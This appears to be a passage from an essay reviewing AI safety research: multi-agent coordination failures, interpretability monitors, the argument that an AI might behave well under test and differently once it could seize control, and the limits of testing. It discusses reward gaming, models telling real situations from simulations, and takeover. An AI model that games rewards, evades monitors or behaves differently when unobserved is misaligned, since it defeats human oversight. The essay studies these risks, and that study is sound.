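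The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. With the personal assistants, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived.

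The remedies differed too. A team leader greatly improved the use of the computing budget. But when only a leader could place the personal assistants' order, failed attempts went no better than if the researchers had rerun them unchanged. A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages did help. It turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46% for an unchanged rerun. In the clinic, a few firm instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent, which had not received them. Appointing a leader therefore worked in Srinivasan's experiments and in one of Paliskara's settings, but failed in another, where a lack of leadership was not the problem.

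Copies of one model also tend to react alike, a weakness that testing them one at a time can't reveal. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people chose between roads after the same warning. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of less than an hour, and none of the agents did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services. For two of the models, the groups used the services much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. The agents chose each service about as often in both cases, but with different numbers they no longer all made the same choice.

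A sceptic who thinks early AI is too fragile to be dangerous could cite these results, since agents that stall, ignore messages and crowd onto one road would be bad at conspiring. That argument is fair for agents that nobody has organised. But a line or two of instructions removed much of the trouble, and a capable agent could presumably write those instructions itself.

### From one period's tools to the next

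Safety researchers' tools also become outdated. For example, reading a model's written reasoning, one of the most useful ways to check on the models of 2025, is becoming less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

This is one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its plans. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December, wrote that the team had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. It now prefers research that is likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words has progressed well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey says the monitors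 are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also spends more time investigating why models misbehaved in real incidents.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly.

The two decisions deserve some weight because these teams know the older programme best and had reasons to defend it. But they are judgments about where to spend effort, and a complete understanding may still prove possible. They provide evidence both for and against the transfer objection. Two leading companies moved away from a whole approach within a few years, much as a sceptic would predict. But the people, the access and some of the methods carried over directly to the new work, and the new monitors are needed because an easier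 tool is becoming less effective. Research aimed at the next 18 months is also more exposed to the objection than the old programme was, since it gives up some generality to be useful now.

### When people are no longer in control

In all these experiments, people were in charge throughout and could stop the system or retrain it. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) that an AI system might behave differently once it had a real chance to take control. He compares this to Shakespeare's King Lear, who divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him and learns what they think of him once they have it.

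Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests and produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could detect this by testing cars on the road. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test on AI, which would mean giving a system a real chance to overpower humanity and seeing whether it took it. A convincing simulation might work instead, but only if the system believed it was real, and more capable systems should be harder to fool.

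Two more of Karnofsky's problems concern ability. If today's systems lack some human capacity, studying them may be like testing medicines only on mice. If later systems go far beyond people, there is no earlier case to learn from. The second problem is as serious as it was in 2022, but the first has become less serious because models can now deceive people and make elaborate plans.

In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that trained systems will have strange, alien motives and that disaster follows. He argues that evolution could not give animals the aim of spreading their genes because they had no concept of a gene, whereas language models learn from human writing, so the concept of goodness is at least available to them. He adds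 that making models into decent assistants has not been very hard. He thinks people who were alarmed in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile under the name Sydney, should take some comfort from how seldom later models have behaved like that.

That comfort is reasonable, but it comes from situations in which the systems had little power. Carlsmith has argued elsewhere that this is the main difficulty, because developers can train and test a system only where its mistakes are survivable, and it must then behave well where they are not. He thinks a system might be safe without perfectly human values, and even with odd motives, if it reliably turned down any chance to seize power. So Carlsmith and Karnofsky disagree less than their tone suggests. Both think the question is how far good behaviour extends, and that developers can't test the most important case.

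More testing of the usual kind doesn't close that gap. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. A million copies that each met one such situation could still misbehave up to 3,000 times. The 0.3% limit also doesn't apply to kinds of situations that the tests left out.

So far, failures have carried over to new systems better than remedies have. Reward gaming has persisted through every change tested so far, and training on bad behaviour in a narrow area has made both large and small models behave worse in general. Teams of agents did worse than single agents in most of the settings tested. However, the size of each effect varied so much between models that results from one model could not have predicted it in the next. Remedies such as chains of supervisors, safety training by conversation and team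 leaders worked in some settings and failed in others. Part of this contrast may come from what researchers choose to publish, since a failure that recurs makes a better paper than one that disappears. Remedies also face a stricter test, because they have to work every time, whereas one bad case is enough to show a failure.

Experiments can give stronger evidence that a method of supervising superintelligence will fail than that it will work. If a method breaks down when the supervised model is only slightly more capable than its supervisor, there is little reason to trust it when the gap is enormous, and researchers can discard it now. If it works at every gap researchers can test, it deserves more trust than an untested method, but it could still fail at the next larger gap.
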